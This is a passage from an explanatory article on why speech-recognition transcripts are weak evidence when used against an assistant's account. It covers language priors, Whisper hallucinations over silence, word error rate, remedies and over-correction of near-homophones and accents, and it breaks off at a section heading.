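# When one machine learning model's output is offered as evidence against another's

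## What it means to use one model's output as evidence against another

A speech recogniser is a machine learning model that turns recorded speech into text, a technology also called automatic speech recognition (ASR). An assistant is a general-purpose AI model, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, that converses with a user. Now that both are in everyday use, people have begun to use the output of one as evidence against the other. A disputed output is a transcript, answer or score from one model that someone presents to contradict another model or a person.

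Suppose a user gives an assistant a recording of a museum talk and asks for a summary. The assistant writes that, according to the speaker, the traders came home with forty new species. The user remembers the talk differently, runs the same file through a transcription app and pastes in a line from the result: "the traders came home with forty new spices". The user says this is the actual transcript and proves the assistant wrong.

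The user may well be right about the word, but the pasted line is a second model's estimate of what the recording contains. The recording is still on the user's phone. How strongly the line supports the user's claim depends first on what information each model had.

### What each model had access to

In the museum case, the argument is about a recording. The recogniser had the audio, but the assistant may not have, depending on the product. Some models take in sound directly. In ChatGPT's dictation feature, a model first transcribes the speech and the user can edit the text before sending it, as OpenAI's *Voice Dictation* help page explains. An assistant that receives a talk this way has no sound to check the words against. It summarises a transcript, so a user who pastes in a conflicting transcript is comparing the output of two recognisers, one of which the user may not have noticed.

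The text shown on screen during a voice conversation can mislead. OpenAI's documentation for its Realtime API, which developers use to build voice applications, explains that the models take audio directly as input while a separate recogniser transcribes the user's words. It warns that the transcript may diverge from the model's interpretation and tells developers to treat it as "a rough guide". A user who cites the transcript is therefore citing the recogniser's output rather than the audio the assistant received.

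Users may also dispute what a voice assistant said aloud. Suppose a user records a spoken reply on a second phone, transcribes it, and compares the transcript with the assistant's later statement of what it said. The speech recogniser worked from the sound in the room, while the assistant, by the time of the argument, typically has at most a text log of the conversation. How closely that log matches the sound depends on how the product makes speech. In the original ChatGPT Voice, one model transcribed the user, a language model composed a reply, and a third model read it aloud, according to OpenAI's introduction to GPT-Live, a newer voice system. In such a system, the log contains the text that the third model read from. The later Advanced Voice Mode processed and generated audio within a single model. Software built on models of this kind can receive the assistant's audio and a text transcript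 of it as two separate streams, with a third for the user's words, as a developer's forum post, *Realtime Transcription Mismatch and gpt 4o transcribe latest*, describes. The log is good evidence of the words intended for the reply, but weaker evidence of what came out of the loudspeaker. The phone recording is better evidence of that, provided that someone listens to it and does not just read its transcript.

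When a user pastes in a second chatbot's answer, often neither chatbot has a recording. The second chatbot had only the question as the user typed it and whatever it learned in training or looked up, unless the user also supplied the audio or the log of the first conversation. If asked whether a speaker said that traders brought home "species" or "spices", it can draw on the history of trade, but without the audio or log it can only infer the word from what a speaker would be likely to say. If the user did supply the app's transcript, the second chatbot's agreement with it adds very little, because that agreement is based on the same line of text.

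### How a speech recogniser turns sound into words

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) describes the three separate parts of older speech recognisers: an acoustic model that matched audio to speech sounds, a pronunciation model that matched speech sounds to written characters, and a language model that matched characters to words and longer stretches of text. Current systems combine all three in one network. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 and many applications still use, is a convenient example because *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives its settings in full.

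The software first converts the recording to 16,000 samples per second. It then cuts the signal into 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart, and measures the energy in each of 80 frequency bands for every window. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. Whisper handles 30 seconds at a time, so each spectrogram has 3,000 columns.

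An encoder then turns the grid into features. Two small layers first merge neighbouring columns, leaving 1,500 columns, one for every 20 milliseconds. Further layers convert each column into a long list of numbers that represents the sound at that moment in the context of the sound before and after it. The average word in natural conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, chapter in *Speech and Language Processing*), so about a dozen lists cover one word.

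Last comes the decoder, which writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. If X stands for the encoder's features and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens, the probability of a whole transcript is a product:

P(y₁ … yₙ | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, X)

Every factor after the first depends on both the sound and the words already transcribed. The language prior enters through those earlier words. It is what the recogniser has learned about which words are likely to follow which, apart from the sound.

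The museum talk shows how the two can differ. Jurafsky and Martin describe a common way of adding a separate language model to a recogniser. For each candidate sentence, the software adds the logarithm of its probability given the sound to the logarithm of its probability as text, weighting the second term and adjusting for length. With equal weights and equal lengths, this amounts to multiplying the two probabilities. Suppose the sound alone gives "species" a probability of 55% and "spices" 45%, but after "the traders came home with forty new" the language prior gives "spices" 80% and "species" 20%. The product for "spices" is 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36, and for "species" it is 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.11. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 77% and 23%, so the recogniser writes "spices".

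The figures are made up, and a modern recogniser does the weighing inside a single network rather than keeping the two sums separate. If anything, that leaves a reader of the transcript worse off. The transcript shows only the winning word, not that another word came second or how much of the winner's lead came from the audio.

### Three designs of decoder

The strength and source of a recogniser's language prior depend on its design. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) sorts current recognisers into three generations, all still in use.

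The oldest of these designs has no language model. It uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which assigns a letter or a blank to every short slice of audio, then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. For the spoken word "dinner", it might output d, i, i, n, n, blank, n, e, r, r, which becomes "dinner" because the blank keeps the double n from merging into one. Jurafsky and Martin explain that CTC does not implicitly learn a language model because it treats each label as independent of the others, given the audio. Developers who want a language model must add it separately.

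CTC is still in use. An IBM model described by Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues (2026) in *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* was the fastest on a widely used public ranking in early September 2026. The phrase "no language model" needs care here, though, because Kingsbury and colleagues trained the encoder partly to help predict the outputs of a large language model (LLM), a network trained on huge quantities of text. They then discarded the component that made those predictions, so no language model runs when the finished system transcribes, but the encoder may retain some of what the LLM had learned about wording.

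Whisper belongs to the second generation, in which the decoder learns its language prior from transcripts. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with text from the internet, and by learning to predict the text, the decoder also learned which wording is typical of such text. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". They also trained it to use the transcript of the preceding audio, hoping that longer context would help resolve unclear sound. An error early in a recording can therefore become part of the context for what follows.

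In the newest design, the decoder is an LLM that developers trained on text before connecting it to audio. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which an encoder processes the sound, an adapter converts the resulting features into a form the LLM can take as input, and the LLM writes the transcript. The report lists the LLM's world knowledge as one advantage, since it helps with homophones and ambiguous names. This is the broadest form of the language prior, because the LLM has learned from far more text than anyone has paired with recordings.

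An LLM decoder also accepts instructions. Users of some Qwen-Audio versions can supply a list of expected terms, earlier transcripts as context, or a request to polish the text. Polished text may not be verbatim, which is harmless in meeting notes but a problem in an argument over exact words.

The designs overlap. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes the previous Alibaba model, in which a CTC component drafts a transcript and an LLM writes the final version from the audio and the draft. Transducers, another family, add to CTC a small component that takes account of the text so far. The ranking that Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues maintain, described in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), covered 74 open-source models in March 2026. Of these, 32 had a purpose-built decoder of Whisper's general type, 26 used CTC, 12 used an LLM and 8 used a transducer, with hybrids counted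 twice. A person who pastes in a transcript will rarely know which kind of model produced it.

### Word error rate, confidence and hallucinated text

Developers usually report accuracy as a word error rate (WER). To calculate it, someone first prepares a reference transcript by ear. Software then aligns the recogniser's output with the reference and counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I). With N for the number of words in the reference:

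WER = (S + D + I) / N

The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. All errors count equally. Suppose a tenant says, "Um, I did not sign the lease", which is seven words, and three recognisers each drop one word. Many evaluations delete fillers such as "um" from both texts before scoring, so the table gives the rate with and without this step.

| Transcript | Missing word | WER on all words | WER after removing fillers |
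|---|---|---|---|
| I did not sign the lease | um | 1/7 = 14.3% | 0/6 = 0% |
| Um, I did sign the lease | not | 1/7 = 14.3% | 1/6 = 16.7% |
| Um, I did not sign lease | the | 1/7 = 14.3% | 1/6 = 16.7% |

When the error rate is calculated on all words, losing "not" counts as much as losing "um". Excluding fillers removes "um" from the count but still gives "not" the same weight as "the", although only losing "not" turns a denial into an admission. The measure can even give a better score to a transcript that reverses the meaning than to one that preserves it. *SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a recorded talk whose reference transcript includes "you have not changed the story". One commercial recogniser dropped the "not" and had an error rate of 8.33%. Another kept it but added "Uh, well" at the start of the sentence, and had an error rate of 16.67%.

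WER also counts differences of style as errors, such as "going to" where the reference has "gonna", unless the software standardises both texts first. More important for an argument like the one about the museum talk, a WER is an average over a test set. An app with a WER of 5% makes about five errors for every hundred words of speech resembling its test material, but the user can't tell from that figure whether "spices" is one of them. To work out a WER for the talk itself, the user would need a reliable reference transcript, which would already settle the argument.

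A confidence score, the probability a model assigns to its own output being right, is more specific to the individual word. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) explains that in recognisers like Whisper, software takes this score from the probabilities the decoder computes as it writes. The 77% for "spices" in the invented example is such a score, and it came mostly from the surrounding sentence rather than the sound. A score is well calibrated if it matches the model's actual accuracy, so that 80% of the words given 80% confidence are right. Even a well-calibrated score doesn't measure the transcript's weight as evidence, which depends on how much more probable the pasted line is if the speaker said "spices" than if the speaker said "species".

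Both candidates in the museum case correspond to a sound the speaker made, whereas hallucinated text consists of fluent words in a transcript that match nothing in the audio.

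## How speech recognisers produce text that nobody said

Suppose the museum speaker stops for half a minute while a colleague fixes the projector. The phone records only the hum of the room, so the correct transcript of that stretch is blank. A recogniser may still write a sentence there, and it will look no different on the page from the sentences the speaker did say.

### Why silence can produce a sentence

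Speech rules out almost every candidate for the next word, but a hum rules out very few. During a hum, the word's probability given the preceding words and the audio X, P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, X), is therefore close to the language prior, P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁), which depends on the preceding words alone. To leave the passage blank, the decoder has to rank the token that ends the transcript above every possible first word. Zolkepli (2026) says in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that Whisper's decoder is worst at stopping, because it was trained to write fluent text.

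Suppose, to use invented figures, that given the hum, the decoder assigns 30% to "Thank" and 20% to the end token, and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of other tokens. It writes "Thank". Each later token is much more probable than that first word was: "you" gets 95%, "for" 60%, "watching" 90% and the end token 95%.

Whisper has a built-in filter for such cases, and the same figures show how text gets past it. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software drops a segment only if the model's estimate that it contains no speech exceeds 0.6 and the average log probability of its tokens falls below −1.0. Here the average is (−1.20 − 0.05 − 0.51 − 0.11 − 0.05) / 5 = −0.38, so the sentence stays even if the no-speech estimate is 0.99. The paper adds that, in practice,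 this estimate is often unexpectedly low as well.

Experiments confirm that the sound has little influence on what the decoder writes when a recording contains no speech. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) cut or extended 200 such recordings to various lengths. When an altered recording produced text, it matched the text from the original only 18% to 31% of the time.

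The model can contain the information that nobody is speaking even when it produces words. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the activations inside Whisper's decoder, meaning the numbers that pass between its layers. They used 800 clips, half of them speech. The classifier separated speech from non-speech perfectly at most layers, although Whisper had produced coherent words for both.

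The type of decoder matters too. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) disabled the last stage of the encoder in a CTC recogniser and a transducer, so that the features no longer guided the transcript properly. Both recognisers produced garbled or repetitive text, and none of the 354 outputs the researchers judged was a fluent invention. They conclude that losing the connection to the audio is necessary for hallucinated text but not sufficient. A plausible reading is that the decoder also needs a language prior strong enough to compose a fluent sentence.

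### Stock phrases and repetition loops

The sentences that appear over silence are surprisingly uniform. In a larger experiment with 301,317 recordings, Barański and colleagues found that "thank you" made up about 25% of Whisper's hallucinated outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10%. The ten most common outputs accounted for over half. A credit to the Amara subtitling community and "hello everyone welcome to my channel" appeared further down the list.

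These phrases are typical of online video, and Barański and colleagues attribute them to Whisper's training on video transcripts. Aparin and colleagues explain that this probably happens because nobody checked the training data by hand, so some silence, noise or music was paired with arbitrary text. If a video ends with music while the caption shows a thank-you to the viewer, the model learns to associate the music with that text.

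Repetition loops have a different cause. In text, a phrase that has just appeared twice is likely to appear a third time. The audio normally breaks this pattern because the speech continues with different words. When the audio doesn't break it, each repetition makes the next more probable, until the decoder outputs the end token or reaches its length limit. Glazer and colleagues traced such loops to specific interactions between Whisper's encoder and decoder, which suggests that the loops are partly due to how the decoder uses the audio.

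A speech recogniser's settings determine how long it can keep repeating itself. In *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR*, a 2026 paper on speakers with a motor speech disorder, a small Whisper model first had a character error rate (WER calculated on characters) of 103.57%. The clips averaged 2.4 seconds, but the software allowed up to 200 tokens for each. Blocking repeated phrases, searching more alternatives and tying the token limit to the clip's length cut the rate by 26 percentage points.

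Models from the same family also differ. Zolkepli built 1,440 clips in which a word or phrase is repeated a known number of times. Whisper large-v3-turbo is a faster version of large-v3, with four decoder layers instead of 32. On its worst 5% of clips, it wrote at least 18 times as many repetitions as the clip contained. The full large-v3 model had no such excess at the 95th percentile.

### The founding study and its reruns

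Most discussion of the problem goes back to *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). It used recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 segments averaging ten seconds and sent them to OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023.

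Hallucinated text tends to change when the same audio is transcribed again, so Koenecke and colleagues compared transcripts from April and May instead of checking every one by ear. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but the April transcript added softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the May transcript added sticks dipped in egg wash. The researchers selected segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than the human transcript, then reviewed them manually. They found hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This figure is probably too low, because the search would have missed invented text that was the same in both transcripts.

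The 187 segments yielded 312 transcripts with hallucinated text, and Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of these as harmful. Some of the harmful transcripts added violence, some contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and others resembled a broadcaster's speech or directed the reader to a website. In one case, the speaker described a boy who was about to take an umbrella, but the transcript described someone who "killed a number of people".

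Hallucinated text appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the comparison group. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses explained the difference. Non-speech sound took up 41% of the average recording from speakers with aphasia and 15% in the other group, and in a statistical model, a larger share was associated with more hallucinated text. Within each group, though, segments with hallucinated text differed only slightly from the rest in their share of non-speech sound. Among speakers with aphasia, the averages were 42.4% and 40.6%. Pauses therefore raise the risk of hallucinated text but are a poor predictor of which segments will contain it.

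In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments again, and only 12 still produced hallucinated text. Some drop was expected because they had picked these segments for failing, but chance can't account for one this large, since 312 of the 374 spring transcripts had contained hallucinated text. They attribute the drop to an update to Whisper in late November. A further sample of 250 segments, mostly from speakers with aphasia, produced one new hallucination.

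They also reported no comparable hallucinated text from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI or RevAI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison was small and biased against Whisper, because it covered only the 187 segments on which Whisper had already failed, and another service might fail on different ones. Even if a service hallucinated in 1.4% of segments, the chance of seeing no hallucinations in 187 would be 0.986¹⁸⁷, or about 7%. Clean results from five companies are better evidence than from one, but the test can't establish a hallucination rate for any of them.

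Practitioners have reported much higher figures. *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) quotes a researcher who found hallucinated text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings, and a developer who found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. These reports are anecdotal, but they needn't conflict with the spring 2023 rate of 1.4%, which is per ten-second segment. An hour of audio contains 360 such segments. If segments fail independently at that rate, an hour-long transcript would contain about five hallucinations on average and have a more than 99% chance of containing at least one.

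### Tests on recordings without speech

Koenecke and colleagues needed human transcripts to identify hallucinated text. Later researchers avoided that need by using recordings without speech, where any transcribed words must be wrong. Barański and colleagues removed everything with voices or music from four sound collections and added artificial noise and silence. Whisper large-v3 produced letters or numbers for 40.3% of the resulting files.

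Other studies of the same model report figures from 21% to 100%. Much of the spread comes from what the researchers count, as results on UrbanSound8K, a collection of street noises such as jackhammers and idling engines, show. Aparin and colleagues ran large-v3 on it, as did Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, and *AURA* (2026), a paper on editing a recogniser's activations.

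| Source | What counts as a failure | Rate on UrbanSound8K |
|---|---|---|
| *AURA* | Any output | 98.00% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper's two-part filter would keep the segment | 95.98% |
| *AURA* | Output that remains after standardising the text | 89.18% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Text that remains after a filter using only the no-speech estimate | 76.08% |

The second row depends only on the two scores, not on the written text. Whether punctuation counts as output can matter just as much. On Zolkepli's 42 clips of room tone, large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% but produced some output, even if only a full stop, for all 42. Zolkepli also switched off Whisper's safeguards, including the one that retries a doubtful passage with more randomness.

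The choice of sounds also makes a large difference. With the definition and settings unchanged, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala measured rates of 76.08% on street noises, 44.25% on a general set of environmental sounds and 21.35% on a third collection. Clip length has an irregular effect. When Barański and colleagues cut their 200 recordings to one second, 52.1% produced text. The figure was 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty.

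None of these is the rate for ordinary speech, where the sound constrains the decoder most of the time. Zolkepli comes closer by searching 8,000 clips from each of several existing collections for two obvious faults: words where a separate detector found no voice, and runs of six or more identical tokens. Large-v3 produced these faults in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of noisy YouTube extracts, but in 2.94% of clips from recorded meetings, 0.39% from conference calls and 0.01% from carefully read speech. These figures are minimums, because the search would miss an invented sentence in the middle of real speech.

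A recording of speech can contain long stretches without speech. Barański and colleagues took 80 spoken clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it or on both sides. A loop or a known stock phrase appeared in 0.3% of transcripts with one-second additions and in 44.5% with thirty-second additions. The half-minute at the projector is therefore a risky part of the museum recording, even if the talk around it is clear.

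### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to remove silence from the audio before it reaches the recogniser. A voice-activity detector, which is a small separate model, marks where someone is speaking so that the software can cut the rest. Another remedy is to delete known stock phrases from the finished transcript. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared both with their own method, which changes Whisper's activations. They collected the activations for non-speech clips that produced text and for those that didn't, found the main directions in which the two groups differed, and removed the components along those directions during transcription. One version does this for every recording, while a gated version does it only when Whisper's own estimate of the probability that there is no speech is at least 5%.

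The table gives their results for large-v3. The first column averages the three sound collections, and the other two use clearly read audiobooks.

| Method | Non-speech clips that still produce text | WER on speech | Speech clips wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added remedy | 47.2% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| List of stock phrases | 44.1% | not given | not given |
| Voice-activity detector | 5.2% | 2.67% | 0% |
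| Changed activations, gated | 4.1% | 6.17% | 2.86% |
| Changed activations, always on | 0.9% | 12.95% | 10.50% |

The detector performs best overall, since it removes most of the hallucinated text and improves accuracy on speech. But audiobooks are an easy test, because a professional reader is easier to detect than a quiet voice at the back of a room, and any speech the detector misses never reaches the recogniser. Detectors also vary in quality. In tests by Barański and colleagues, one called Silero cut the share of transcripts with loops or stock phrases from 21.3% to 0.2%, while an older one called WebRTC cut it only to 12.5%.

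Phrase lists can remove real speech along with hallucinations. Barański and colleagues left "thank you" off their list because people really do say it, although it was the most common hallucinated phrase. Their list, together with a step that removes loops, cut WER on padded recordings from 104.8% to 17.1%, and to 6.5% when they also used Silero. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala gained very little from their own, shorter list. Zolkepli found that lists work best on audio already known to be blank. On clips without a voice, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a listed phrase, but so did roughly a fifth of its outputs on clips with speech.

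Aparin and colleagues also changed activations, but in the encoder. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then shifted the ten features that best predicted hallucinated text, a technique called steering. On 26,963 non-speech files, the hallucination rate for large-v3 fell from 86.88% to 27.33%. WER on clear English audiobooks rose from 2.11% to 3.70%. On Chinese, character error rates rose from about 10% to between 60% and 66%. Aparin and colleagues point out that their autoencoder had probably never processed Chinese speech in training, but the remedy in this form would still be useless to a Chinese speaker.

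Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, can teach a model to leave silence blank, but the model may also learn to leave speech blank. With one method tested in *AURA*, the rate of invented text on street noises fell to 4.8% after five passes through the training data and to 0.97% after 25, but by then WER on clear speech had risen from 2.19% to 15.21%. Zolkepli examined a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training. It wrote words for 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for the model it started from, but it also recovered fewer short spoken phrases (41.1%, down from 68.0%).

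Zolkepli trained models on silence labelled as blank and on synthetic voices saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. In 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included the spoken phrases, adding them reduced words over voice-free audio in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of the room-tone clips, but still did so for 47.8% of voice-free clips from real recordings, a deliberately hard set that Zolkepli had assembled from large-v3's failures. It was also less accurate than the original model across 58 languages.

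Users usually can't tell which of these remedies an app applies. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, popular software for running models at scale, doesn't offer most of Whisper's own safeguards. The same recogniser may therefore be less reliable in one product than in another.

### Recognisers released in 2025 and 2026

Newer recognisers still produce hallucinated text, though several do so less often. The best evidence from real speech is *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3,611 clips from company earnings calls. Annotators compared the output of seven recognisers with the audio and marked words that had no counterpart in the sound. Four of the recognisers were versions of OpenAI's Whisper, and three were Nvidia models (two of Canary and one of Parakeet). All seven produced hallucinated text, in 21.4% to 43.8% of clips, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI's models.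 Barański and colleagues chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed most, so these percentages don't measure how often hallucinations occur in everyday use.

The recognisers also tended to hallucinate the same text. Thirteen words and phrases, among them "thank you", "okay" and "you know", appeared on every model's list of hallucinations. Ten phrases made up 83% of the hallucinated text from Parakeet, a transducer, which fits the idea that a weaker language prior yields short fragments more than whole sentences. Even so, a language model used to grade severity classified more than a quarter of Parakeet's hallucinations as seriously distorting the meaning.

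When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out parts of recordings, Whisper inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops. Recognisers with an LLM as decoder inserted 38 times fewer and hardly looped, even though they have the strongest language prior, which might be expected to cause more insertions. The exception was IBM's Granite Speech, which compresses the audio heavily before the LLM receives it and did fall into loops. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that the design of the encoder matters more than the size of the LLM. Whisper large-v3 also inserted many words into intact recordings of Indian-accented English, so insertions don't always require damaged audio.

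Recent speech recognisers still produce text from recordings that contain only noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did this for 25.2% of a set of noise recordings, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. The system proposed in the paper did so for 4.5%, but its developers had put together the set.

An LLM decoder can also depart from the audio in ways that older recognisers rarely could. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists translating part of what was said, dropping most of it, and following an instruction in the recording. If the museum speaker told a colleague to "summarise that in French", the recogniser might conceivably output a French summary. The paper's test set consists of collected failures, so it doesn't show how common such failures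 are.

OpenAI reported that, in an internal test with background noise and silence, its December 2025 transcription model produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 and about 70% fewer than the company's previous models. The number that remained can't be worked out from these percentages. In July 2026, OpenAI offered Whisper users two even newer models in *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe*. Many have not switched, and Zolkepli counted about 4.6 million downloads of Whisper large-v3 a month, eight times as many as for its nearest open rival. Some open rivals were themselves trained on transcripts that Whisper had produced.

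### What a reader can see without the audio

Sometimes a reader has only the text because the recording is gone. Burke and Schellmann describe a medical transcription tool, built on Whisper and used for an estimated seven million visits, that erased the original audio.

Some hallucinated text is easy to spot. Subtitle credits, invitations to visit a website and messages thanking viewers don't belong in a transcript of a tenancy dispute or a doctor's appointment. People do repeat themselves once or twice, but a clause that repeats a dozen times is almost certainly a loop. A sudden change of language is suspicious if the speakers share only one. Timestamps are also useful, because a word takes about a quarter of a second to say. A three-second gap has room for about twelve words, so a transcript that puts forty there can't be right.

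As a general test, however, such signs are weak. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) measured how well each one separates clips with hallucinated text from clips without, using large-v3's output on the HALAS recordings. A score of 50% is equivalent to guessing, and 100% is perfect separation. The number of characters per second scored 68.2%, the improbability of the wording according to a language model 66.0%, and the presence of a known stock phrase 53.8%. Repetition scored 50.3%, presumably because only 18 of the 3,611 transcripts contained a loop. A loop is strong evidence of hallucination when it occurs, but a transcript without one may still contain hallucinated text.

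Combining the signs didn't help much. Jasiński and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the hallucinated text and raises few false alarms. A classifier scored 62.8% with access to a correct transcript and 37.7% without it. Gemini 3 Flash, an assistant model given a description of Whisper's typical hallucinations, scored 32.8% without the correct transcript, so asking a chatbot whether a transcript looks genuine is a weak check.

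Invented text can seem plausible because the decoder chooses words that are likely to follow the preceding ones, and a reader without the audio judges a sentence by much the same standard. In one of Koenecke and colleagues' recordings, a speaker tells of a girl who called her father to rescue a cat from a tree. Whisper transcribed the story correctly and added "That's my daughter." The added sentence is short, grammatical and on topic, but the speaker never mentioned having a daughter.

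## Errors caused by similar-sounding words and by accents

Speech recognisers more often replace a spoken word with a similar-sounding one than invent a sentence that isn't in the recording, like the one about the daughter. Words or phrases that sound almost alike, such as "species" and "spices", are called near-homophones. Confusing them can produce an error that is harder to catch than an invented sentence, because anyone who checks the recording will hear a word in the right place with roughly the right sound.

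### How the language prior decides between near-homophones

When two words sound nearly alike, the audio fits both almost equally well, so the recogniser chooses between them largely by using the surrounding words. In the invented figures for the museum talk, "the traders came home with forty new" made "spices" four times as probable as "species" before the sound was considered. The recogniser would write "species" only if the sound favoured it by more than four to one. A clear recording might provide that much evidence, but one made on a phone at the back of a hall might not.

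Suppose 100 speakers say this sentence, 80 with "spices" and 20 with "species", so the prior of four to one is exactly right. All the recordings are poor. In three-quarters of them, the sound favours the word the speaker used by three to one, and in the rest it favours the other word by three to one. A recogniser that used only the sound would be right 75% of the time for either word. One that also used the prior would write "spices" every time, because sound that favours "species" by three to one can't outweigh a prior that favours "spices" by four to one.

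| Word the speaker used | Speakers | Correct from sound alone | Correct from sound and prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| spices | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| species | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Either | 100 | 75 | 80 |

The prior raises overall accuracy from 75% to 80%, but all 20 people who said "species" now have the wrong word in their transcript. This error, called over-correction, occurs when the recogniser writes the expected word instead of the one the speaker used. Real recordings vary in quality, so the effect is rarely this complete, but the language prior still reduces errors for people who say the expected thing and increases them for people who say something else.

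This is a problem for anyone who wants to settle an argument with a transcript, because people tend to argue about the surprising parts of a conversation, where the prior is most likely to be wrong. These parts might be an odd claim, a slip of the tongue or a denial where everyone expected an admission. In the invented example, the transcript reads "spices" whatever the speaker said.

### Testing over-correction with minimal pairs

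For *CARB*, Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that separates the influence of sound from the influence of context. They recruited 138 adults from 54 countries, most of them non-native speakers of English, and collected 43 hours of speech. Each item pairs a question or other context with a short answer, which participants read aloud exactly as written. Some answers fit the question, and others sound like the right answer but make no sense. For example, the scripted answers to "What is a group classification called?" include "species" and "spices", and those to "Where does an ocean fish live?" include "in the ocean" and "in the motion". *CARB* loosely calls these minimal pairs, a linguistic term for two words that differ in a single sound.

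Many items came from errors that recognisers had made in educational apps, so the material is harder than ordinary speech. For example, one participant's line is "The gail is leaping", where the intended answer was "The girl is sleeping".

Al-Ali and colleagues tested eight recognisers: Whisper large-v3, five Nvidia models and two versions of wav2vec2, an older CTC model. Overall word error rate (WER) ranged from 12.4% for the best Nvidia model to 33.9% for the weaker wav2vec2. Whisper's was 12.7%. WER also varied greatly with the length of the answer.

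| Length of answer | WER, from best to worst recogniser |
|---|---|
| Single word | 34–68% |
| Phrase | 10–32% |
| Sentence | 7–24% |

A single word gives the decoder no neighbouring words to use, and even the best recogniser made about one error for every three such words. Using context reduces errors on average. Among three Nvidia models with the same size and training data, the one with a CTC decoder had a word error rate of 20%, while the two transducers, which also use the text so far, had 14% and 15%.

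To measure how context affects the transcription of unexpected answers, the researchers joined the recording of each question to the recording of its answer, had the recognisers transcribe both together, and kept only the words of the answer. Adding the question cut overall WER by 2% to 8%. WER fell most for single words and strongly accented speech, and least for answers that didn't fit the question. In those answers, the recognisers also replaced the spoken words with the expected ones more often than they did without the question. The invented table shows the same pattern of fewer errors overall but more over-correction when the speaker said something less likely.

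So the same recogniser may write "spices" when it transcribes the whole museum talk and "species" when it gets only the disputed word. Which setting is better depends on the purpose. Al-Ali and colleagues point out that leaning towards the expected phrase helps a voice-command system but makes a pronunciation tutor hide the learner's mistakes. The same problem affects anyone who wants to know exactly what a speaker said.

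For CARB, three English tutors also rated how strong each speaker's accent was. WER was 1.4 to 2.3 times as high for heavy accents as for native speech, depending on the recogniser. The tutors then judged whether the pronunciation in 402 recordings was acceptable, to test whether mispronunciation explained the difference. Whisper still made errors in about 40% of the accented answers they accepted, compared with 48% to 68% for the Nvidia models and 71% to 80% for wav2vec2. Al-Ali and colleagues conclude that accent alone caused the extra errors.

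That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The 402 recordings came from two speakers, so the 40% can't be generalised to all accented speakers. More than half of the test answers are single words, which produce high error rates anyway, so accent may not explain all of these errors. The tutors were unanimous on only 68% of the recordings. When an Egyptian participant read "spices", for example, one tutor marked the word as mispronounced and the other two accepted it. The exercise does show that a recogniser can get a word wrong even when human listeners find nothing wrong with the speaker's pronunciation.

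### How accents create new near-homophones

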